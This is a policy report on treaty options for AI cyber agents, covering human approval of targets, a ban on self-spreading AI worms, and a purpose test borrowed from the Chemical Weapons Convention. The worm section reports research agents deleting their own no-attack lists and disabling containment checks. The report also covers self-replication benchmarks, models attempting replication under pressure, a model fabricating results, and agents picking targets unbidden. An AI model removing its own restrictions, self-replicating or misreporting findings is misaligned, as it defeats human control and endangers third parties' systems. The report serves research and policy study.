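An operation against Taiwan in July 2026 is a clearer example of what the ban is meant to prevent. According to AI Central's summary of an analysis by Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity firm, suspected Chinese-linked hackers ran up to eight agents at a time, built on freely available software. Over four days, the agents mapped 21 government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. After compromising the primary targets, the agents moved on by themselves to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.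 The evidence comes from one firm, but if its account is accurate, the agents chose critical infrastructure as a target without an order. The reported harm was again theft, not disruption.

### How the talks on physical weapons have gone

Governments have tried for years to agree on a similar rule for physical weapons. In February 2026, officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, at a summit on responsible military AI. The summit's non-binding declaration had twenty points, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. Only 35 countries signed it, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want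 responsible use but fear falling behind their rivals.

The expert group on autonomous weapons met again in Geneva in September, and the question then went to the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. WGCU reported before the conference that at least fifty countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were set to oppose them. The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, while seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reported that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Any of the convention's 128 parties could block stronger wording, and activists said that Russia and the United States had done so.

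In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons. Autonomy is harder to give up because it improves many kinds of weapon, and several of the states that would have to agree already use it.

Cyber agents barely figure in any of these mandates. The Geneva talks concern lethal weapons under a convention on conventional arms, and the UN has dealt with cyber operations separately. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's power can kill, but a delegate in Geneva would first have to persuade the others that the software was the kind of weapon under discussion. The A Coruña principles arguably cover military cyber units that use agents, but not civilian intelligence services, and they are not binding. The UN's Global Mechanism could take up the subject but has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. A bilateral route may therefore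 be more promising. The American and Chinese leaders took that route in 2024 when they agreed on human control of nuclear weapons.

### A human decision in an operation that takes minutes

The rule could require a person to approve a list of organisations before the agent starts. This version is the easiest to follow, since an operator can confine an agent to certain network addresses, and the 2025 attackers apparently worked in much this way. But intrusions rarely stay inside one organisation. An attacker may get into a water company through the firm that services its pumps, and an agent that breaks into that firm on its own initiative has chosen a target, possibly in a third country. Requiring approval for every machine would prevent this, but it would interrupt the agent hundreds of times and remove most of its speed.

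Asking for approval also creates traffic that a defender may notice, so attackers who want to stay hidden have reason to let the software act without it. Just Security describes "agentic implants", small models that attackers install on a compromised system to make tactical decisions without outside guidance, and reports that Google has seen early versions in use. Under a strict rule, spies and soldiers would have to give up this advantage, which is one of the main attractions of such tools.

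A weaker version would let the agent act while a person watches and can stop it. This could work for an operation that lasts days, but if the agent needs four minutes, the supervisor will learn of the damage afterwards. Even a timely approval is not always a real decision, because the person usually knows only what the agent has reported. The operators of the 2025 campaign relied on a model that invented some of its results. Someone who approves the next step because of a fabricated finding complies with the rule but does not control the operation.

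The most workable reading of the rule is probably that a person must set the permitted targets and time limits in advance, and that the agent must stop at those limits. Infrastructure could never be a permitted target, which brings the rule close to the pact that Rosen and Kraprayoon want. Rivals would still have trouble checking compliance, since the attacker keeps the record of who approved what.

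Automated defence raises a similar difficulty. Many organisations already let software block traffic or isolate an infected laptop without asking anyone. A sensible rule would leave this alone, because the software acts only on its owner's machines. Warships likewise carry guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically. But a defensive program that disables a foreign server has chosen and attacked a target without a human decision, and the server may be a hospital computer that the intruders hijacked. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper on energy systems and smart grids, finds that current regulation lacks guardrails for autonomous defensive measures with cross-border consequences.

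Governments do not always separate cyber defence from offence. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the United States promises to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption". If negotiators exempted "defence" without confining it to the defender's own networks, a state could send an agent into another country's systems and call the operation defensive.

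## The case for banning AI agents that spread by themselves

Setting an agent's targets in advance achieves little if the agent can copy itself to machines nobody listed. Both the Beijing red lines and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* treat this ability as a separate danger. A self-propagating AI agent copies itself, or what it needs to run, to other machines on its own. Simpler programs have done the same since the 1980s, and their history is the best evidence for a ban.

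### How a worm spreads

A network worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, usually without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Each copy looks for machines it can reach, checks them for a flaw it can exploit, and uses any flaw it finds to start another copy.

A worm spreads like an infection because every copy searches for more machines to infect. Suppose that at the start one copy can infect K vulnerable machines an hour, and that a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected. That share then grows by about K × a × (1 − a) an hour. Early on, the number of copies doubles at regular intervals. Later, most attempts reach machines that are already infected, and the spread levels off. Defenders can slow it by blocking the worm's traffic, patching machines or removing copies. The worm dies out if the average copy produces fewer than one new copy before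 someone removes it.

Whoever releases a self-spreading agent loses control of it because the copies run on other people's machines, usually with no list of where they are. A stop command works only if every copy checks for it, and defenders or rival criminals could use the same channel to trace the person who released the agent or to take it over. Any mistake in the agent is copied to each new machine.

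### Six worms and their limits

| Worm | Reach | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morris, 1988 | About 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet | Overloaded university and government computers |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes | Failures at cash machines, an airline and an emergency call centre |
| Conficker, 2008 | Several million machines, with 1.7 million still infected in late 2011 | Infections in British and French military networks, and years of cleaning up |
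| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | About 100,000 machines, most of them in Iran | An estimated 1,000 Iranian centrifuges |
| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries | Disruption at a third of England's hospital trusts, at a cost of about £92 million |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies in more than 60 countries | More than $10 billion |

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, tried to limit his worm by having it check whether each machine was already running a copy. In case administrators faked a positive result, he had it install itself one time in seven anyway. That rate was far too high, and machines filled up with copies until they stopped working. A friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help.

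The Slammer worm had no built-in limit on its spread. It carried nothing destructive, and its traffic alone did the damage. The worm fitted into a single small message and at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy becomes 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. No one could have responded in time, and the worm slowed only because it saturated the network and operators began to block it.

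Conficker's creators kept some control over the worm. Infected machines checked every day for instructions at a new set of web addresses, which the worm calculated from the date. Security companies and internet registries worked out the addresses too, and registered or blocked them first. The creators responded by raising the number to 50,000 a day, spread across more than a hundred domain endings, and by letting infected machines pass updates to one another. The defenders' effort, a rare case of worldwide cooperation against a worm, hampered the creators but did not clean the infected machines.

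Stuxnet was the most carefully limited of the six. It had a narrow trigger, could spread from an infected USB stick to only three computers, and stopped spreading on a fixed date in June 2012. It still reached tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Natanz, which helped a security firm in Belarus find it.

WannaCry, which demanded a ransom, contacted an unregistered web address and shut down if it got a reply. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address on the first day without knowing that this would halt the spread. The attackers collected roughly $140,000, far less than the English health service alone lost. NotPetya had no such central switch. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread using stolen passwords as well as software flaws, so it could take over patched machines. Multinational companies with an office in Ukraine,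 such as the shipping firm Maersk, lost much of their worldwide networks.

Stuxnet used several zero-days, but most of these worms did not need secret flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch for the flaw behind both 2017 worms had been available for months. The same was true of Slammer, and Microsoft had patched Conficker's flaw about a month before that worm appeared. A ban on using zero-days would therefore have done little to prevent most of the damage in the table.

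### What an AI agent adds

Earlier worms used a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by patching a known list of vulnerabilities. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine. It runs on an open-weight model that anyone can download and that fits on a single graphics processor. Infected machines with a suitable processor run the model, and smaller devices send their queries to those machines.

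The researchers released the worm fifteen times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Windows and Linux systems and small connected devices. On average it identified the flaw on 31 machines, took full control of 23 and installed a working copy on 20. Only 44 percent of individual attempts to take control succeeded. The others usually failed because the model wrote faulty attack code, but other copies then tried again, which made up for many of these failures.

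The worm exploited three flaws published in April and May 2026, after its model's training had ended, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts once it could read the public advisories. Such attacks shorten the time defenders have to install a patch. The worm did not discover any previously unknown flaws (zero-days). A more capable model could look for them as it spread, though Guan and colleagues did not test that.

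Such a worm spreads slowly because it reasons about each target. The Toronto worm made hundreds of calls to its model per target and took about five days to reach half the network, so an alert defender could have stepped in. The researchers expect the delay to shrink as models and hardware improve.

An AI worm also needs access to a model. It can copy the model's weights as it spreads, which requires large transfers and powerful machines, or it can copy only its small control program and use a commercial model through an account. The second kind could spread to almost any device, but the company that runs the model could cut it off by closing the account. The Toronto team chose an open-weight model partly to show that a worm can work without such a company.

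The test network was also easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, none ran security software that could intervene, and each could reach all the others. The model ran on a shared pool of processors outside the simulated machines, so the reported speeds may be optimistic. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up its own model on a captured machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts. Trevor Horwitz, security chief at TrustNet, says in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that inconsistent systems and security tools would make real networks harder to attack. He expects attackers to begin by using AI for parts of an attack. Page (2026) also reports in *You can't patch your way out of it* that not all experts were alarmed.

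The most important result for a treaty is that agents removed the worm's built-in restrictions without being told to. The worm's code listed addresses it must not attack, and on several occasions an agent found the list and deleted the address it was going to attack next. Other agents removed a check meant to stop copies from starting outside the laboratory. The barriers that held were outside the simulated machines, where the agents could not reach them.

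In one run, which the researchers left out of their main results, they had accidentally packaged administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread very fast. After eighty hours they shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which started a second wave.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers began measuring these skills before anyone built a complete AI worm. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested thirty models from eight families, each with a program that let it run commands on a computer. One mid-sized open-weight model copied itself in 70 percent of trials. But the agent already had access to the machine it was copying to, so the test did not measure whether it could break in.

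*RepliBench* (2025), a benchmark from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks, covering how an agent obtains money and computing power, steals model weights, installs a copy and keeps it running. The first five models tested could rent cloud computers and write self-spreading programs, but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that lasted. AISI concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication.

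On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. Many of the tasks use simulated services, and UK AISI does not treat success on every part as proof that a model could replicate from start to finish. Failure is stronger evidence, since a model that fails essential parts probably cannot replicate.

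In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit Palisade Research told each agent to break into a test server and install a working model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, or 81 percent, while Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had a 6 percent success rate. GPT-5.4 had a 33 percent success rate but refused more than half the time. These commercial models could not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen, instead. A smaller Qwen model, which did copy itself, also had a 33 percent success rate.

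In another demonstration, one prompt started that smaller model on a computer in Canada, and it copied itself through the United States and Finland to India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. In the controlled tests, a larger Qwen model produced a working copy in 19 percent of runs against the first server, 9 percent against the second and 6 percent against the third. At those rates, a worm with only one try at each step would complete the chain about once in a thousand attempts, so a real worm would need the persistence that the Toronto copies showed.

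The Palisade servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, login details that a real server would rarely expose, and the processors needed to run a model. The agent also knew its target's address. Air and colleagues think finding suitable, vulnerable servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle, because few machines have such processors. Finding them gets easier as capable models get smaller.

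All these experiments test whether a model can replicate when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of computers. For now, the case for a ban rests mainly on the risk that people will release such an agent deliberately or carelessly.

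### What the ban would say

The simplest ban would forbid releasing an agent that copies itself to other people's machines without authorisation. The drafters would have to specify whose authorisation counts. The Beijing text and the Global Call's example both mention only explicit human approval, which a general could give before launching a worm at another country. Requiring permission from the owner of each receiving machine would prevent this, while leaving companies free to run self-copying agents on their own networks.

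A ban would also have to define what counts as a copy. A rule limited to model weights would not cover an agent that copies only its control program and uses a model through a stolen account. It also would not cover attacks that spread as text, in which each agent that follows the malicious message already has its own model. In a test setting, the Morris II experiment passed a self-replicating instruction between AI email assistants. *AgentWorm* (2026) later described a similar attack on OpenClaw, a widely used agent system.

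The Global Call's example covers both development and deployment, so it would probably have stopped the Toronto experiment. A ban on release alone would permit such research, but laboratory rules would then matter a great deal, since agents escaped into outside systems during tests in 2026. Guan and colleagues want independent reviewers to check containment before such work begins, and they want minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and shutdown.

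A softer agreement could allow some self-spreading agents but attach duties to them:

- a cap on the number of copies, or a fixed list of networks they may enter;
- an expiry date after which every copy deletes itself;
- a means of shutdown, which the sender would have to use if the agent strayed.

Stuxnet had versions of the cap on spread and the expiry date, so states can build such limits. The Toronto results suggest that an AI agent may remove them if they hinder it. The duties would be more credible if the model stayed on the sender's servers and every copy had to consult it, because the sender could then stop all the copies at once. Attackers would dislike this, since the constant traffic would help defenders find the copies and trace them to the sender.

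Developers have meanwhile relaxed their own rules on autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once listed it in its safety policy among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The campaign for red lines hopes to build on company thresholds, which now cover autonomous replication less than they did.

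### Why this may be the easiest limit to agree

Distinguishing military networks from civilian ones is even harder for a worm that enters any machine it can, and nobody can recall the worm once it is released. The law of armed conflict already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A ban on self-propagating agents would apply that principle to a particular tool and extend it to peacetime.

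A government that releases a self-spreading AI agent also puts its own country's networks at risk. NotPetya, which has been attributed to Russia, damaged Russian companies even though it could spread only by a fixed set of methods. An AI worm would keep looking for weaknesses on any network it reached, including those in the country that released it. Governments would therefore have a more selfish reason to comply with a ban than with most other limits on cyber operations.

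States would give up relatively little under the ban. Spies want to stay hidden in a few chosen networks, and a worm attracts attention. Commanders want to strike at a chosen moment and know the result, which is difficult when thousands of copies act independently. A worm also reveals the software flaws it uses to every other country. A state could still use AI to find flaws and run intrusions, as long as its agents did not spread by themselves.

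A breach of this ban would be easier to notice than a breach of the rule on human targeting, where only the attacker knows who approved each target. A worm leaves copies on its victims' machines, and private researchers obtained and analysed all six worms in the table. Researchers could show that a program spread by itself, although proving who released it would take longer.

### Reasons to doubt it

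Stuxnet is an awkward precedent for the ban's supporters. It caused little known damage outside its target, and it could reach a plant with no internet connection because it spread by itself. A state planning to attack an isolated military network may see no substitute for a weapon that does this. Supporters can reply that a fixed program built for one plant is very different from an agent that improvises. That may persuade people that AI worms are worse than Stuxnet, but it will not convince an air force that they are useless. A ban with an exception for isolated military networks might attract more signatures, but governments would then argue over which networks qualified.

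Criminals will not sign a treaty. They probably made Conficker, and the Toronto worm needed only a free model and one powerful processor. Guan and colleagues conclude that controls run by AI companies would not help halt a worm of this kind. A treaty could still oblige its members to prosecute people who release worms and to help one another block the worms, as the registries did with Conficker. These measures would be slow to take effect against a worm that spreads as fast as Slammer, but would work better against one that takes days.

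Some self-copying software is useful. Cloud services routinely start more copies of a program when demand rises, and a broad definition could catch agents that do the same. A ban limited to copying without the machine owner's permission would handle these cases well. It would still ban worms that enter strangers' machines to repair them, and past experience suggests that it should. In 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed the missing patch. Welchia had an expiry date, but its traffic still disrupted networks, including Air Canada's check-in system. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and patch flaws, which an owner could permit on its own network.

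The ban's most serious weakness may be that a government could deny responsibility for an attack. NotPetya looked like ransomware, and about eight months passed before the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military. Investigators often link attacks by comparing code, which is partly how they connected WannaCry to North Korea. An AI worm that writes new attack code for each victim, using a model that thousands of people have downloaded, would leave them less to compare. A government could also claim that its agent had escaped from a laboratory. To remove that excuse, the ban would need to treat careless release as a breach too.

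### How governments responded to the worms

After the Morris worm, the United States prosecuted the worm's author, who received probation and a fine. It also paid for an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University that other countries copied. In 2017, after WannaCry had spread using an exploit leaked from the National Security Agency, the White House published its process for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it for its own use.

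Western governments responded to WannaCry and NotPetya by publicly blaming North Korea and Russia, bringing criminal charges and imposing sanctions. The United States charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 over WannaCry and other attacks, and six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over NotPetya and other operations. The European Union's first cyber sanctions, in July 2020, covered both worms. Russia and North Korea denied involvement. The White House had called NotPetya reckless and indiscriminate, but neither it nor its allies then proposed outlawing worms. Most researchers hold the United States and Israel responsible for Stuxnet, but neither country has officially acknowledged it.

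No UN text forbids self-spreading code as such. The UN's 2015 norms ask states to seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools, which is much weaker than a promise not to release them. The closest wording to a ban is in rules for civilians who hack during wars, published in 2023 by legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross. One rule is not to use malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian systems indiscriminately. Government cyber forces are instead covered by the general law on indiscriminate attacks, which applies only in armed conflict.

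## The case for judging by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does

Few people have an honest reason to release a worm, but most AI systems that can attack a network also help people write and repair software, so a treaty covering them would need some way to separate the two uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, solved the same problem with industrial chemicals by defining a weapon according to what its holder intends to do with it, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion.

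### How the criterion works

The purpose test is in Article II of the Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces. The article defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Every such chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons.

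The Convention permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not rely on poisoning anyone, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

Phosgene caused most of the deaths from chemical weapons in the First World War, and companies now use millions of tonnes of it a year to make foam and hard plastics. A plant that pipes phosgene straight into its plastics line holds no weapon, but if the owner fills shells with the same gas, both the gas and the shells are weapons. A state with no plastics industry that kept forty tonnes in tanks could be in breach of the Convention before anyone filled a shell, because the quantity would not fit any permitted purpose.

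Inspectors cannot watch every toxic chemical, so the Convention has three lists of chemicals to monitor, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and each state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with smaller-scale commercial uses. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, for chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and OPCW inspectors may visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes.

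The schedules determine what inspectors monitor, but the ban is wider. Chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water, is on no schedule, but OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had used it as a weapon in Douma in 2018.

The criterion also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, since it applies to toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents, which were on no schedule when the Convention took effect. Brown and Friedman's *A Cyber Warfare Convention?* describes such agents as outside the treaty. Its inspections did not cover them, but holding them as weapons was still illegal. After attackers used a Novichok agent on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, member states agreed to add this group of agents to Schedule 1. The change, the first ever made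 to the schedules, took effect in June 2020.

AI makes judging by purpose more valuable. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites research showing that drug-discovery software can generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of which are not on any regulator's watchlist. Under Article II, any of these compounds is a weapon if someone makes it to poison people.

According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the Convention has 193 member states. Each must pass national laws that apply it to companies and individuals. India's law, which the legal database Indian Kanoon reproduces, copies the purpose test almost word for word. The test proved awkwardly broad in the United States. Prosecutors used the 1998 law that implements the Convention against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover and caused a minor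 burn. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Congress had not meant the law to cover so minor a crime. A cyber version would need a threshold of severity, or it would treat the tools of every password thief as prohibited weapons.

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice. Brown and Friedman noted in 2014 that no state had ever done so, and explained that an accuser needs substantial evidence and may fear becoming the next target. Later crises did not lead to one either. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help in identifying the poison, and in Syria the organisation relied on fact-finding missions and a special investigation team.

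### Why a list of dangerous models would date

A capable AI model, like phosgene, can be an industrial input or a weapon. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* distinguishes what an item is designed to do from how it is used, giving the example of a gun, which is built to harm whoever it hits but which police officers can use for good ends. A treaty that listed banned models would be out of date almost at once, because developers release new ones every few weeks and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain and rename it.

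Numerical thresholds also miss some capable systems. A 2023 American executive order singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Gupta and Reddie object that small, specialised systems can be just as useful in war. They point out that Ukraine's army runs models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. The Toronto worm also ran on a small model.

Attempts to define the weapon have not worked either. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* notes that arms control depends on precise descriptions of what it covers, and that no definition of a cyber weapon is universally accepted. *Confidence-building and international agreement in cybersecurity* criticizes the draft treaties Russia began circulating in the 1990s, arguing that a promise to ban "information weapons" has little use if nobody can say what one is. With a purpose test,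 negotiators could leave the technical definition broad, because the permitted purposes would exempt ordinary software.

### Proposals for a cyber weapons convention

Russian officials were among the first to suggest the chemical treaty as a model. Just Security discusses how Vladislav Sherstyuk, a senior Russian security official, invoked it, and argues that a cyber treaty could reduce risks even if governments signed it mainly for appearances. Kenneth Geers, in *Cyber Weapons Convention* (2010), also considered the chemical treaty a useful model and was impressed by its near-universal membership and by how far chemical weapons had lost their legitimacy. *A treaty for governing cyber-weapons* (Arimatsu, 2012) separated the question of whether cyber warfare needs new rules from the question of whether it needs an arms control treaty, which others had conflated. FPRI's *international convention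 for the peaceful use of cyberspace* (2014) used lessons from three earlier arms control successes to draft a convention covering the development, spread and use of cyber weapons.

These proposals borrowed the treaty's general approach. *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) asked experts whether the general-purpose criterion would work for cyber weapons. One favoured "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation". Another saw no other way to write prohibitions for cyberspace, but said that intent is always very difficult to determine. Pleil and her colleagues went on to recommend penalties for using cyber weapons (ESMT Berlin, *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves*, 2024). Euronews (2024) carried a similar argument, that bans on malicious acts can outlast changes in technology.

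A ban on malicious cyber acts would adopt only half of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, because it would let a state build and store any cyber capability it liked. Under Article II of the Convention, a state breaks the treaty as soon as it holds a chemical for a prohibited purpose.

Recent AI treaty proposals draw more on the Convention's inspection system than on its purpose test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the OPCW as a model for overseeing AI computing power, because the ingredients and factories for chemical weapons also have civilian uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites states' declaration of 97 chemical weapons production facilities as a precedent for declaring and inspecting AI data centres. Neither proposal needs a purpose test for particular AI systems, since both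 would control the hardware.

Gupta and Reddie define an AI system as weaponised if it is deliberately used to cause harm, gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict or materially help with either, or if it has an "objective immediate capability" to do so. They include capability because intent is hard to prove and a rule based on intent alone does too little to prevent harm. Under their definition, a system that can generate zero-day exploits is weaponised whatever its developer intended. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a substance's power to kill is never enough by itself to make it a weapon.

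### A draft clause and three cases

Adapted to AI, the definition in Article II might read:

> "AI cyber weapon" means an AI system that can enter, alter or disable computers without their owners' consent, together with any exploits and stolen passwords supplied to it, unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes and its configuration, access and computing power are consistent with those purposes.

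The permitted purposes could be software development, research and teaching; protecting computers with their owners' consent; law enforcement under a court's authority; and military work that involves no intrusion, such as logistics. Members would promise not to develop, hold, transfer or use anything that met the definition.

**A general coding model** would usually be legal under the draft clause. Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and restricted access to it, which is consistent with a permitted purpose despite the model's skill with zero-days. Gupta and Reddie's definition would probably make the same model a weapon, along with many tools that defenders need. The draft clause handles this case better, but it has trouble with an open-weight model of equal skill. That model's developer also intends it for writing software, so publishing it would break no rule.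 Someone who downloaded it, removed its safeguards and used it to attack a bank would hold a weapon, but by then nobody could withdraw the model.

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) suggests that the design of AI tools may soon shape world order as much as their users' choices do. A test of the holder's purpose gives little weight to the developer's decision to publish. The Convention partly addresses this for chemicals by requiring members to obtain an end-use certificate before they export a Schedule 3 chemical such as phosgene to a non-member. A developer who posts model weights online has no buyer who could sign such a certificate.

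A security firm's attack-testing agent looks much like a weapon. Companies hire such firms to find out how an intruder would get in, so the firm may remove the model's refusals and supply it with exploits and password-cracking tools. The agent's purpose is protective, and the evidence is a contract with the client and a setting that confines the agent to the client's network. Replacing the client's addresses with those of a foreign power company would take seconds and make the agent a weapon, whereas a plastics company that uses phosgene would need shells and filling equipment to turn it into munitions. A purpose-based rule would therefore have to apply to each copy of the agent with its current settings, and anyone who bought a copy would need a permitted purpose of their own.

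A military unit's attack agent would be illegal under a clause that judged by purpose, because breaking into foreign networks is not a permitted purpose. The AI agents of every foreign intelligence service would be illegal too, so no major power would sign the clause as drafted. Governments could narrow it by prohibiting only certain purposes, such as damaging power grids or hospitals. The unit could then keep its agent unless it prepared the agent for a forbidden target. The narrower clause would still go further than the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure, because a state that had equipped an agent to shut down a foreign grid would be in breach before it launched the agent. If accused of a breach, the unit could reply that it needed the agent to train its own defenders.

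### Where the analogy breaks

The Convention allows a similar defence, since states may make nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes, but only in amounts far too small to fight a war with. The treaty can also exempt plants with a capacity below one tonne from its definition of a weapons production facility. By contrast, the copy of a software tool used to train defenders is also enough for an attack, and its holder can make more copies. An expert interviewed by Reinhold and colleagues contrasted the hundreds or thousands of tonnes that most military chemical programmes need with a cyber programme that "could literally be one laptop".

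Quantity is also some of the best evidence of intent. A government can lie about why it owns forty tonnes of phosgene, but it still has to account for that amount. Cyber inspectors would have no such evidence and would have to infer intent from what they saw, which Brown and Friedman doubt they could do. They expect an offensive cyber centre to look much like a software company and to be indistinguishable from a defensive command post.

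Governments have stretched the permitted purposes even for chemicals. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, which the Convention permits. Member states did not decide until December 2021, by a divided vote, that using aerosols of such drugs was inconsistent with that exception. A cyber treaty that permitted "protective purposes" would invite similar disputes.

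*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a more sweeping objection, calling it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because the two are the same technology in different settings. It argues that chemicals, by contrast, are at least partly separable. This overstates the difference, since the phosgene in a shell is the same as the phosgene in a plastics factory, and the purpose criterion exists to deal with such cases. The objection is stronger on verification, because inspectors can measure what goes in and out of a chemical plant but cannot observe software in the same way.

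The biggest difference between chemical weapons and cyber operations is that states had already outlawed chemical warfare before they negotiated the Convention. They banned asphyxiating gases in war at The Hague in 1899 and, after the gas attacks of the First World War, banned the use of chemical weapons again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The negotiators of the 1990s therefore agreed on which purpose to prohibit and needed only a way to recognise it. States have no such agreement on cyber operations. They accept espionage, and many are building units for disruption.

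Brown and Friedman think chemical weapons were also easier to give up because they were not very useful. Their effects depended on the wind and weather, and storing them was expensive and dangerous. Cyber weapons are effective and still improving, and they do not leave the gruesome pictures that turned people against poison gas. One of the interviewed experts thought a cyberattack with massive effects on civilians might persuade the public that such attacks are morally unacceptable, but WannaCry's disruption of English hospitals did not have that effect.

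The same comparison offers supporters some encouragement. Brown and Friedman found that the number of states holding chemical or biological weapons fell most immediately after the two conventions opened for signature. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so states will sometimes give up a weapon without being able to verify that their rivals have done the same. The timing does not prove that the treaties caused the drops, and some countries gave up chemical weapons before any treaty required it.

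### Evidence of purpose

Courts already infer the purpose of software when they try people for possessing attack tools under laws based on the Cybercrime Convention, which exempts authorised testing. But prosecutors can seize computers and question suspects, and no international body could do that to a foreign army.

Some evidence is available in the software itself. Reinhold and Reuter (2021), in *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model*, propose judging software before anyone uses it, from features such as its capabilities, the flaws it exploits and its similarity to known malware. An AI agent's configuration would supply more:

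- whether someone has removed the model's refusals;
- which exploits and passwords it has been given;
- which networks it may enter, and whether their owners agreed;
- its written instructions, which often state the goal in plain language;
- how much computing power its holder has assigned to it.

Removing a model's refusals is weak evidence of hostile purpose on its own, because security firms do it too. The instructions given to a model can also misstate the purpose. According to Anthropic, the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. The list of permitted networks is better evidence, because a tester can show the owner's consent and an attacker cannot. An agent that finds its own targets would have no such list, but the lack of one would count against a holder who claimed to be testing a client.

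Measuring computing power could partly replace the missing quantity test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that advanced AI chips, like nuclear material, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain. A firm with ten clients does not need ten thousand agents running at once, and a state that ran that many would have to explain why, as it would if it held forty tonnes of phosgene. Such a test would reveal only the largest campaigns and would miss one the size of the July 2026 operation against Taiwan.

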